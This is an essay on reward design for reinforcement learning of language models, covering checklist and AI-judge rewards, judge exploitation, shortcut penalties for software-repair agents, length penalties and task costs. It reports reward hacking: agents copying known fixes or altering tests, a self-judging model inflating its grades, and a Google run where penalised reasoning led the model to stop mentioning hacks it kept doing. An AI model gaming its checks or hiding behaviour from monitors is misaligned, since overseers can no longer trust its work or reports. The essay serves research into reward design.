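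Both limits were necessary. On the smallest model, quality was 4.01 with both limits, 2.16 without the lower one and 3.51 without the upper one. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model restored quality but removed nearly all of the improvement in constraint satisfaction, which rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

CALIF needs no AI judge during training, but it improves constraint satisfaction less than half as much as the ordinary reward does. Much of the missing gain may have had little value, because answers that went from failing to passing lost an average of 2.05 points in quality under the ordinary reward, compared with 0.28 under CALIF.

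### From a prompt to a checklist

Code can check how many words a definition has, but not whether it is clear. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes Soft-RLVR, a method from the company Cohere for requirements that code cannot check.

1. Before training, a language model turns each prompt into a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight.
2. During training, an AI judge answers each question separately for every rollout.
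3. The reward is the fraction of questions answered "yes".

Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". An answer with three bullet points about Paris that uses the word "travel" meets two of the three requirements and earns 2/3.

The researchers trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on prompts whose constraints code could check, but used those checks only to measure the results. The model's score on the IFEval benchmark rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. Training directly on the exact checks instead raised it to 88.9%.

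### What averaging gains and loses

Averaging the judge's verdicts on K checklist items reduces the effect of its random mistakes. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If the judge's errors are independent across items, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). With eight items, the largest possible standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.18. The benefit is smaller when errors occur together, for example if a fluent style makes the judge lenient on every item.

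The disadvantage is that failed answers earn reward. If only full success should count, an answer that meets six of eight items deserves 0, but a perfect judge would give it 0.75. Adding items reduces the noise without removing this bias. If an imperfect judge accepts a satisfied item with probability p′ and rejects an unsatisfied one with probability q′, a failed answer that meets a share Δ of its items earns on average

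(1 − q′) + (p′ + q′ − 1)Δ

Dash and colleagues measured p′ = 0.873 and q′ = 0.717 for the smaller judge. A failed answer that meets six of eight items would therefore earn about 0.73 on average, so its expected squared error would be at least 0.53. When the same judge gave one verdict on the whole answer, it wrongly accepted 34% of failed answers, for an expected squared error of 0.34. With these figures, the checklist is less accurate than the single verdict for any failed answer that meets more than about half of its items, however long the list. The harm in training may be smaller, because GRPO's baseline removes the error that all rollouts in a group share.

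Checklists did much better on correct answers. The smaller judge accepted 87% of satisfied items, but only 48% of fully correct answers when it judged them as a whole. The difference arose partly because the judge also considered the answer's content, which the exact checks ignored.

With the smaller judge, training with the checklist reached 84.2%, compared with 80.8% for a single verdict. With the larger judge, the single verdict was slightly ahead, at 85.6% to 85.0%. This fits the theory that averaging helps most when individual verdicts are noisy.

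The quality of the questions mattered as much as the judge. The next table shows IFEval scores after 200 training steps, with checklists from three sources.

| Judge | Written by the untrained policy | Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Exact constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 75.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| 120 billion parameters | 81.0% | 84.0% | 86.6% |

Replacing the policy's own checklists with DeepSeek-R1's added 7.3 points when using the smaller judge. Switching to the larger judge while keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists added only 1.6 points.

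Dash and colleagues also tried using the model in training as its own judge. Because the same parameters produced both the answers and the grades, the model could raise its reward by grading answers "yes" more often. Its IFEval score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps. In a shorter run, they trained the judge on labelled examples, took several votes per item and penalised "yes" verdicts on failed answers, and the score rose to 77.0%.

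### Nine easy items and one that matters

Suppose a parent writes that a newborn has a fever. The checklist for grading the reply has one vital item, a clear instruction to seek urgent care, and nine easy ones, such as mentioning fluids, using headings and sounding sympathetic. There are three simple ways to combine the item scores. A plain mean counts all ten equally. A weighted mean might give the vital item nine times the weight of each easy one. A third rule gives 0 if the vital item is missing and the plain mean otherwise.

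| Answer | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Vital item required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine easy items, no urgent care | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Urgent care and three easy items | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| All ten items | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The plain mean scores the dangerous answer higher. The weighted mean reverses this order, as would any weight above 6. But the extra weight has no effect when every rollout in a group misses the vital item, because the rewards differ only in the easy items and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Training then reinforces the dangerous answers that meet the most easy items, such as headings and kind words.

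Requiring the vital item prevents this but makes rewards sparse again. If a policy rarely mentions urgent care, every rollout in many groups earns 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several ways of combining checklist items on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and graded it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that each come with a rubric, or weighted checklist. They also graded it on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. An AI judge applied both the rubrics and the physicians' criteria.

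| Training reward | Rubric score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same items in groups, all required within a group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, the rubric score rose while the score on the physicians' criteria fell by more than half. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text. Changing the weights did not help. Grouping the items without changing their wording reversed about a third of the drop.

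ProRubric, the study's proposed method, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It did better than the weighted sum on both measures but still scored far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria, partly because the groups' scores are still added together, so a model can gain by writing more. Merging everything into a single requirement gave a similar score on the physicians' criteria, 36.9, but produced identical rewards within about two thirds of the rollout groups.

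Other methods combine required and optional items. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each item essential or additional. The reward is 0 if an answer fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two of them, and a weighted sum otherwise. On questions about images, the full method beat a reward for the final answer alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the essential items. When an agent breaks a strict rule, *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, applies a penalty within one category of the rubric, and the agent can still earn credit in the others.

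Weights can also have unintended effects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that an AI judge's scores for good and bad answers may differ widely on one item and only slightly on another, so equally weighted items can contribute unequally. *MetaRubric* (2026) adjusts weights during training because fixed weights keep rewarding items the model has already mastered. It moves weight towards the kinds of item the model still misses, while trying to preserve the original priorities.

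### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

The fever example assumes that the judge scores every item correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far models exploit a judge that makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with one AI judge providing the reward. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers as a panel, but their grades were not used in training.

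The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, they identified the items that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited items

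If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted items and the whole panel rejects 39, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge, the medical rate for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

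Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative, but the measure does not separate learned exploitation from chance. A noisy judge will sometimes mistakenly credit an item it rejected 25 steps earlier, even if the answer has not changed in any relevant way. As real improvements become rarer, such mistakes make up a larger share of the new credit, so the rate rises. Other results show that the weak judge did mislead training. Its scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and the medical model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 before falling to 0.277. With the strong judge, the model finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

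Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, an item had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer merely implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

As a partial remedy that takes little extra compute, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. Leaving out 30–50% of the items worked best. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on a difficult part of HealthBench and up to 7% on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

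### Correct verdicts on an incomplete list

Grading every checklist item accurately cannot correct for what the checklist omits. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

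The rubrics' weighting may explain this reversal. About 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test a rubric with more penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to adding up separate items. Its grouped version recovered only about a third of the loss, so both explanations remain possible.

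### The case for checklists

Supporters can reply that the alternatives are often worse. Medical advice and scientific explanations cannot be checked against a stored answer, so developers without a checklist must rely on an overall rating that does not show which qualities are rewarded. Training on checklists also improves some abilities that the checklists do not measure directly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training with even the flawed weighted sum raised Qwen3-4B's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Several of those benchmarks use AI judges, but the model also improved from 41.1% to 44.7% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%.

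A checklist also lets people inspect and repair the reward item by item. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace false credit to particular requirements and count the items that penalised errors, which were few. People inspecting a checklist may not notice that a requirement is missing, but they can add it once its absence causes a problem.

Separate items also let developers check some requirements with code and the rest with an AI judge. In the data Yu and colleagues used to train and test their judge, about 61% of the items had an exact check. For these, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer, such as a time or a position in an image, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy that instead. Removing the program raised the rate of false credit from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses that gave no final answer,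 and from 18.0% to 21.2% on responses written to fool the judge.

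## Penalties added to test results

Besides adding credit for good results, developers can subtract it for unwanted behaviour, such as copying a published fix or writing an overlong answer. In software repair, a penalty for shortcuts eliminated almost all the test passes that a monitor had traced to shortcuts. At Google, a similar penalty accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned its shortcuts less often, but its solutions showed signs of them more often.

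### Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it

Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained agents to repair software with a binary reward for passing a test suite. Each task comes from a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's developers accepted to resolve a reported issue. An automated pipeline separates the change into the fix and its tests, restores the code to its earlier state and builds a checker. It then runs the checker twice:

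1. With the new tests but without the fix, the checker must fail.
2. With both the new tests and the fix, it must pass.

If either result is wrong, an agent repairs the checker.

This procedure rules out checkers that always pass or always fail, but the tests may still not match the instructions. In one task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", yet the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. In another, the test expected a message containing a typo. If the original fix prints the same typo, the checker behaves correctly in both runs, but it rejects a working fix that spells the message correctly.

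The Qwen team therefore had an AI judge screen the tasks. The judge can read files and run commands before deciding whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. On tasks that people had labelled, its F₁ score was 90.8% for clarity and 81.2% for matching when it saw worked examples and the original fix. The matching score was lower because the judge has to infer from the source code what the tests require. Without the examples and the fix, the matching score was 75.0%.

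Poor tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved. Some of these unsolved tasks need better tests or instructions rather than the partial credit that developers often use for them. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

### Penalising a copied answer

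Even a well-matched test suite examines only the final code, so an agent that finds and copies the original fix earns the same reward as one that diagnoses the fault. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it, but an automated review of attempts on the training tasks still found several kinds of suspicious behaviour.

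| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching elsewhere for details of the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tailoring code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Changing how the tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The Qwen team takes the low pass rates in the last three rows as a sign that its precautions made these shortcuts less rewarding. But agents may also resort to the shortcuts when they are already stuck, so the low rates may partly reflect harder tasks.

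To discourage shortcuts during training, a monitor checks each attempt's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final code against a list of suspicious patterns. When it finds a match, the training software penalizes tokens in the attempt. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list.

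A simplified calculation shows how large such a penalty has to be. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability h and a shortcut passes with probability s. The monitor catches a share d of shortcuts and subtracts c from the reward each time. Honest work then earns h on average, while a shortcut earns s − cd, so honest work earns more only if

cd > s − h

If shortcuts pass 72% of the time and the monitor catches half of them, the penalty c must exceed 0.24 on tasks that honest work solves 60% of the time, and 1.34 on tasks that it solves only 5% of the time. A penalty large enough for typical tasks can therefore be too small for the hardest ones, where a shortcut gains the most over honest work. No penalty is large enough if the monitor never detects the shortcut.

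### What the clean passes measure

The Qwen team compared training with and without the monitor on the three repair benchmarks. The team called a pass "clean" if the attempt did not trigger the monitor. The table shows the averages, with the total in the last row.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
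| Passed cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The fall in the total is what one would expect if the model gave up a shortcut that had helped it pass. The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret. They rose because far more attempts were clean, meaning that they did not trigger the monitor. The pass rate among clean attempts was slightly lower with monitored training (61.3%) than without it (64.6%). However, the unmonitored model may have used shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, which would leave easier ones among its clean attempts and raise their pass rate. The clean score also counts all of its shortcut attempts as failures, although it could probably have solved some of those tasks without a shortcut.

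A more basic problem is that the same monitor supplied the penalty and defined "clean". A model that switched to shortcuts the monitor could not recognise would produce the same figures as one that stopped taking shortcuts. Regular updates to the list make this less likely but do not provide an independent measurement.

An independent test would give both models new tasks with no access to existing solutions. People, or a monitor not used in training, would then inspect the passes. If the unmonitored model solved about 60% of the tasks, the penalty had changed habits more than ability. If it solved only about 40%, it had probably learned shortcuts at the expense of learning to repair software. A large drop in the monitored model's score would suggest that some of its clean passes had depended on undetected shortcuts.

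The training curves give some support to the idea that shortcuts displaced learning. Late in the unmonitored run, clean passes fell sharply even though the total pass rate could stay high. But these curves rely on the same monitor. The Qwen team did block network access in a separate experiment, where agents wrote whole projects from a specification.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A model can also avoid a penalty by no longer mentioning the behaviour that triggers it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this appears to have happened. A penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning it wrote before its answer.

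Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of terms related to reward hacking, fell by 61%, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

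These percentages measure different things, but suppose the number of hacks also rose by about 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while the hacks that the model mentioned at all would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

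In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking, although one pair of small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reward hacking is also harder to detect when a model's reasoning doesn't mention it. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The Qwen monitor checks a record of actions and code, so its penalty puts less direct pressure on the reasoning. The penalty can still encourage a model to find actions that are not on the list.

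### Penalties for long answers

Length is easy to measure exactly, so a model cannot hide it from a checker. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and training software cuts off attempts that exceed a limit. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a penalty that increases gradually as an answer approaches the limit. For an answer of L tokens, the penalty is

R_length = −min(1, max(0, (L − 16,384) / 4,096))

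The training software adds a length penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens receive no penalty. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one at the limit of 20,480 tokens scores 0. A short wrong answer scores −1, so the penalty never makes a wrong answer outscore a correct one.

A length limit can penalize sound reasoning, because an attempt that runs out of space before giving its answer counts as wrong. *DAPO* reports that first leaving such attempts out of the update raised accuracy on the mathematics contest AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Another change raised it to 38%, and a gradual length penalty raised it to 41%. These techniques were added one after another, so the last three-point gain may depend on the earlier changes.

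Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small length penalty into a large one. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, three below the threshold and one about 410 tokens above it. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, which gives the longest answer an advantage of −1.73. A wrong answer grouped with three correct ones would get the same advantage. DAPO avoids this by discarding groups in which every answer is correct, but systems that use its penalty without that filter can have the problem.

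Later projects have kept the basic formula. *ReSPO* (2026) uses it with a limit of 8,192 tokens and starts the penalty at 4,096. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts it to agents whose budgets vary, and halves the penalty because its task rewards range from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1.

A stronger length penalty can reduce accuracy. *DARTS* (2026) tried a larger one to speed up training, and performance fell by 2–7% across its test tasks. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a more severe failure, in which accuracy suddenly collapses early in training as answers become shorter. One remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the length penalty only to the groups with the highest shares of correct answers.

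### When longer code earns a higher score

Growing length can also be a sign that the checker is rewarding the wrong thing. The Qwen team encountered this when it trained models to build web pages, with AI judges scoring the results against checklists. Static judges, which relied on source code and screenshots, gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote more and more code for styling and interaction.

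The Qwen team built a judge that uses the page instead of adding a length penalty, which might have shortened the code without making the pages work better. A planning model writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. Software performs them in a browser and records what happens, and the judge scores the recording against the checklist. Training with this judge produced higher test scores and kept the length of the code stable. The team attributes the improvement to scoring the page's behaviour instead of its code. The interactive judge also received the source code, so access to code alone does not explain the padding.

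The static judges agreed with people in only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages, even though their rankings of eight models correlated at 0.81–0.91 with human rankings, a common measure of reliability. Errors that cancel out in a model's average score can still harm training, which uses the score of each page.

Human grading also provides some support for the interactive judge. The Qwen team used the judge to select the best of four attempts at each task, then fine-tuned a model on the selected pages. The model's score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84. There was no comparable result for pages selected by a static judge, so the gain may come partly from the additional training.

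### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes from these experiments that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers must keep improving their checkers as well. The unmonitored repair run fits this view, because its tests accepted more and more solutions that the monitor rejected. Some earlier cases also fit, such as the small reward for runnable queries that seemed to hurt the largest model in *Think2SQL*, and the GPU-code graders that developers had to keep repairing.

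In the monitor experiment, the Qwen team updated its list of patterns throughout training but did not compare the result with a run that kept the original list, which might have worked just as well. The experiment therefore does not show that the reward had to keep changing. In the web-page experiment, one fixed judge worked better than others and did not fail during the run.

The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This rules out a universal checker of program behaviour, however capable the model is, but not a reliable checker for a particular task.

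Exact checkers are a clearer exception. A Sudoku solver remains correct no matter how well a model plays. The model stops learning from its rewards once every attempt succeeds, and the Qwen team also counts this as a failure of the reward. But harder puzzles would solve that problem without a new checker. The argument is stronger for rewards that measure only part of what the developer wants, because a more capable model has more ways to exploit what those rewards leave out.

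Changing a checker can also make it worse. The Qwen team revised the instructions for an AI judge of whole software projects several times. They then measured how often each version picked, from up to four candidates, the project that passed the most tests. Accuracy rose from 57.9% with the first revision to 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth added more detailed rules and prohibitions, and accuracy fell to 59.6%.

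## The work of building a graded reward

Building a graded reward can involve writing the pass-or-fail check, making it report the result of each part separately, deciding how much each part is worth, and closing the loopholes that models find. No published study appears to have measured how developers divide their time among these, so any comparison of shaping effort with checker effort is an inference from prices, interviews and individual projects. This evidence suggests that most of the labour goes into making the check hard to fool, which a binary reward also requires. Partial credit adds little work when a task already has many separate tests, but otherwise it can require a new set of tasks.

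### What each project had to add

In the earlier cases, the extra work depended mostly on what the developers started with.

| Reward | What already existed | What the developers added |
|---|---|---|
| VeRPO's weighted tests | Problems with about 100 tests each | A weighting formula |
| T1's count of checks | Tasks that reported only pass or fail | New tasks with separate checks, and an audit |
| Scores for puzzle moves | The rules of each game | A solver that judges every move |
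| Graded database queries | A reference query for each question | A way to compare queries or their results |
| Checklists | Prompts with no stored answer | A list of requirements for each prompt, and a judge |
| Speed of GPU code | A reference program | Careful timing, and repeated repairs to the grader |

Reporting the parts separately takes almost no extra work when a test suite already does it, and VeRPO's extra arithmetic took under 0.02% of training time. But T1 needed newly generated tasks before any parts could be counted.

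Some weights also take little work to set. Yang and colleagues chose T1's divisor of 20 by looking at how many checks their tasks had, and *Reasoning-SQL* used arithmetic to ensure that no wrong query could outscore a correct one. Finding out whether a formula trains a better model takes more work because it requires training runs.

A checker also costs money every time it runs. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of grading 32,768 answers per step with an AI judge that searches the web. At $35 per thousand searches, 300 steps would cost $344,064 in search fees alone. The project's own reward pipeline cost about $3,818 in GPU time over the same number of steps. Checking can also slow training. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the GPU was nearly idle while a proof checker verified each step on CPUs.

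### The price of a task

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks, and published the results in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI in January 2026. Several interviewees said the usual price was $200 to $2,000 per task. Prices of $20,000 were possible but rare, and were mainly for especially complex software engineering tasks.

These prices cover the instructions and the grader, and sometimes the environment the model works in. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. Hundreds of tasks can share one replica, so a $20,000 replica used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each.

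The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking. One founder said "it takes many many iterations" to check a task for it. The interviewees also found it hard to maintain quality while producing more tasks, because someone has to manage the contractors and verify their work.

The closest thing to a published breakdown of the labour comes from Mechanize, a company that makes and sells training tasks. *What working at Mechanize is like* tells applicants that a typical task takes about a week. It says that having an idea and writing a first grader is "usually the easy part", and that most of the effort goes into making the grader robust, fair and deterministic. It gives no figure for the labour of adding partial credit.

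dot-agi's *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, a copy of a training library from the company OpenPipe, makes the bolder claim that development is two to three times faster when an AI judge replaces handwritten reward functions. Taken literally, this would mean that reward functions take up half to two thirds of development time. But it is a vendor's claim, and that time would include writing the basic correctness check as well as any shaping.

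### Expensive tasks or generated ones

Mechanize's founders argue that developers should spend more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the computing cost of one task as follows:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

If developers reuse the task in five runs, the total computing cost is $2,400. They argue that spending only $100 on the task would then make little sense, because a poor task wastes the much larger sum spent on computing. They expected leading labs to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Mechanize benefits if customers accept this argument.

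The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. The 500,000-token length was a forecast. At the 100,000 tokens that Erdil and colleagues considered typical in August 2025, the same calculation gives $480 over five runs. The token price is what customers paid to use Grok 4, which may be well above the cost of running the model. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, and a reader replied that this was ten to a hundred times too low.

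Tasks can be cheap when they are generated automatically. Li and colleagues produced 37,484 terminal tasks for about five cents each, or less than $2,000 in total. At $200 to $2,000 per task, the same number would have cost between $7.5 million and $75 million. Reinforcement learning on the generated tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 41.2% to 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 22.7% to 32.0% on a harder set.

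The five-cent figure does not cover the researchers' time, the later audit for T1, or the earlier work by others to validate the 639 tasks that Li and colleagues started from. *Tmax* (2026) describes another collection of generated terminal tasks, which also needed quality control. One component flagged checkers that leaked answers, tested too little or did not match the instructions, and another rewrote those that could be fixed.

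By Mechanize's reasoning, cheap tasks can be the better choice when training uses each task only a few times. T1 made one attempt per task in each update and only three or four over the whole run. Its attempts averaged at most about 18,300 tokens, so even at Mechanize's token price, computing cost about a dollar per task, and paying $1,000 for each task would have been hard to justify. But neither Li and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared generated tasks with expensive handmade ones, so their results show that cheap tasks can work, but not which kind gives more improvement for the money.

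Developers may also be able to use a cheaper judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The medical checklist results suggest a limit, because scores from a weak judge kept rising after those from a stronger panel had levelled off.

### A week on an email agent

In the talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) describes a small project in which OpenPipe trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching an email inbox. The training run used about $80 of GPU time, and the project took an engineer experienced in reinforcement learning about a week. The model answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for the task.

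OpenPipe kept the cost down by building the inboxes from about 500,000 emails made public during the investigation of the energy company Enron. A language model read batches of emails and wrote questions with known answers, and an AI judge compared the agent's answers with the known ones.

The team then added about eight small terms to the reward. One favoured answers that took fewer turns. Another penalised the agent more for a wrong answer than for admitting it did not know. Both worked, and the agent took fewer turns and made up fewer answers than the untrained models used for comparison.

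ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of OpenPipe's account, reports that the team tried giving the agent partial credit for finding or opening the right email. This did not speed up training, probably because the agent already gave enough correct answers to learn from. An early version of the reward also gave credit for extra turns to encourage exploration, and the agent learned to repeat its last action until it reached the turn limit.

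The team ran 15 training jobs while tuning the settings. If each had cost as much as the final run, the total would have been $1,200, probably still less than the cost of the engineer's time for the week. Copying a finished design is cheaper. Prime Intellect's bounty listing *ART-E / ART* offered $200 to $800 for adapting the email project to another company's training tools.

Corbitt's best example of reward hacking comes from a different project, a word puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The model made little progress until about step 40, when its reward jumped. It had learned to put every word in every group, and the checker gave this a perfect score because nobody had written a test for group size. This was a false positive in the basic check, so a binary reward would have needed the same fix.

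In *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Corbitt says his team usually needs three to eight short training runs to get an AI judge's instructions right. After 30 or 40 steps, they read some of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs and revise the instructions. Hacks are easy to spot at this stage because a model that finds one uses it as often as it can. Runs cost tens to hundreds of dollars, so the team can afford to start again. At leading labs, he says, fixing a mistake discovered at the end of a very expensive run may have to wait until the next model. He also finds it hard to hire engineers who can build good environments.

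### Searching for a better formula

Developers can automate some of this trial and error. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions for school mathematics problems, in batches of ten. They added each function to a fixed set of basic rewards, trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and ranked the results. They used the ranking to guide the next batch. The search took about 40 hours on one consumer GPU, or 48 minutes per function.

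The best combination reached an F₁ score of 0.795, compared with 0.609 for the basic rewards alone. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same 1,319 test questions to choose the rewards and to measure the final result. A combination of five rewards drawn at random scored 0.047, so adding rewards without testing them can ruin training.

Designers who try several rewards may also find that a simple one works best. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) describes a model that repairs short programs over several turns. The best of the task rewards tried gave 1 in the turn that first solved the problem and nothing for partial progress. Separate penalties of 0.5 discouraged badly formatted actions and continuing after the program was fixed.

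### Easier tasks instead of finer rewards

Choosing different tasks can solve the problem of sparse rewards without partial credit. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a success rate of one in 64, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success about 22% of the time, and a group of 64 does about 64% of the time. Larger groups therefore also help, but they use more compute.

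One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As the model learns from the easier tasks, it becomes able to solve some of those at 0%, and developers can drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible, so a second person should first try it without seeing the solution.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this approach on a path-finding puzzle. Ten branches of ten points each lead out from a centre, and the model must find the path to a given endpoint. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded, so ordinary training taught it nothing. Two methods that score each step by how much it changes the chance of success also failed, because that chance stayed at zero.

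The researchers then used stronger models, which could solve 65% or 85% of the puzzles, to estimate the chance of success. The step scores were nonzero about half the time or slightly more, but the trained model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated words.

Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points each, worked without changing the algorithm or the binary reward. Other easy puzzles did not help. The model learned to explore only two paths when the puzzles had two long branches, and to look up the answer without searching when they had five very short ones. The easier task has to require the same skill as the harder one, as with the factory puzzles.

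These results are evidence against step scores that depend on reaching the final answer. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test partial credit from an independent check, such as a reward for each correct link in the path. That kind of reward did get training started on the factory puzzles.

The choice between the two remedies may depend on how much work each takes. Easier path puzzles take almost none, because a program can generate them with fewer branches. An easier version of a real software fault may take as long to build as the original, and if the fault already has tests with separate results, partial credit takes less work to try. *RLVP* recommends intermediate credit only where the model can reach some of the intermediate goals, and rewarding only the final result where it can't reach any. It advises developers to put more of their effort into penalties for harmful actions that a program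 can recognise.

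## Testing a shaped reward before and during training

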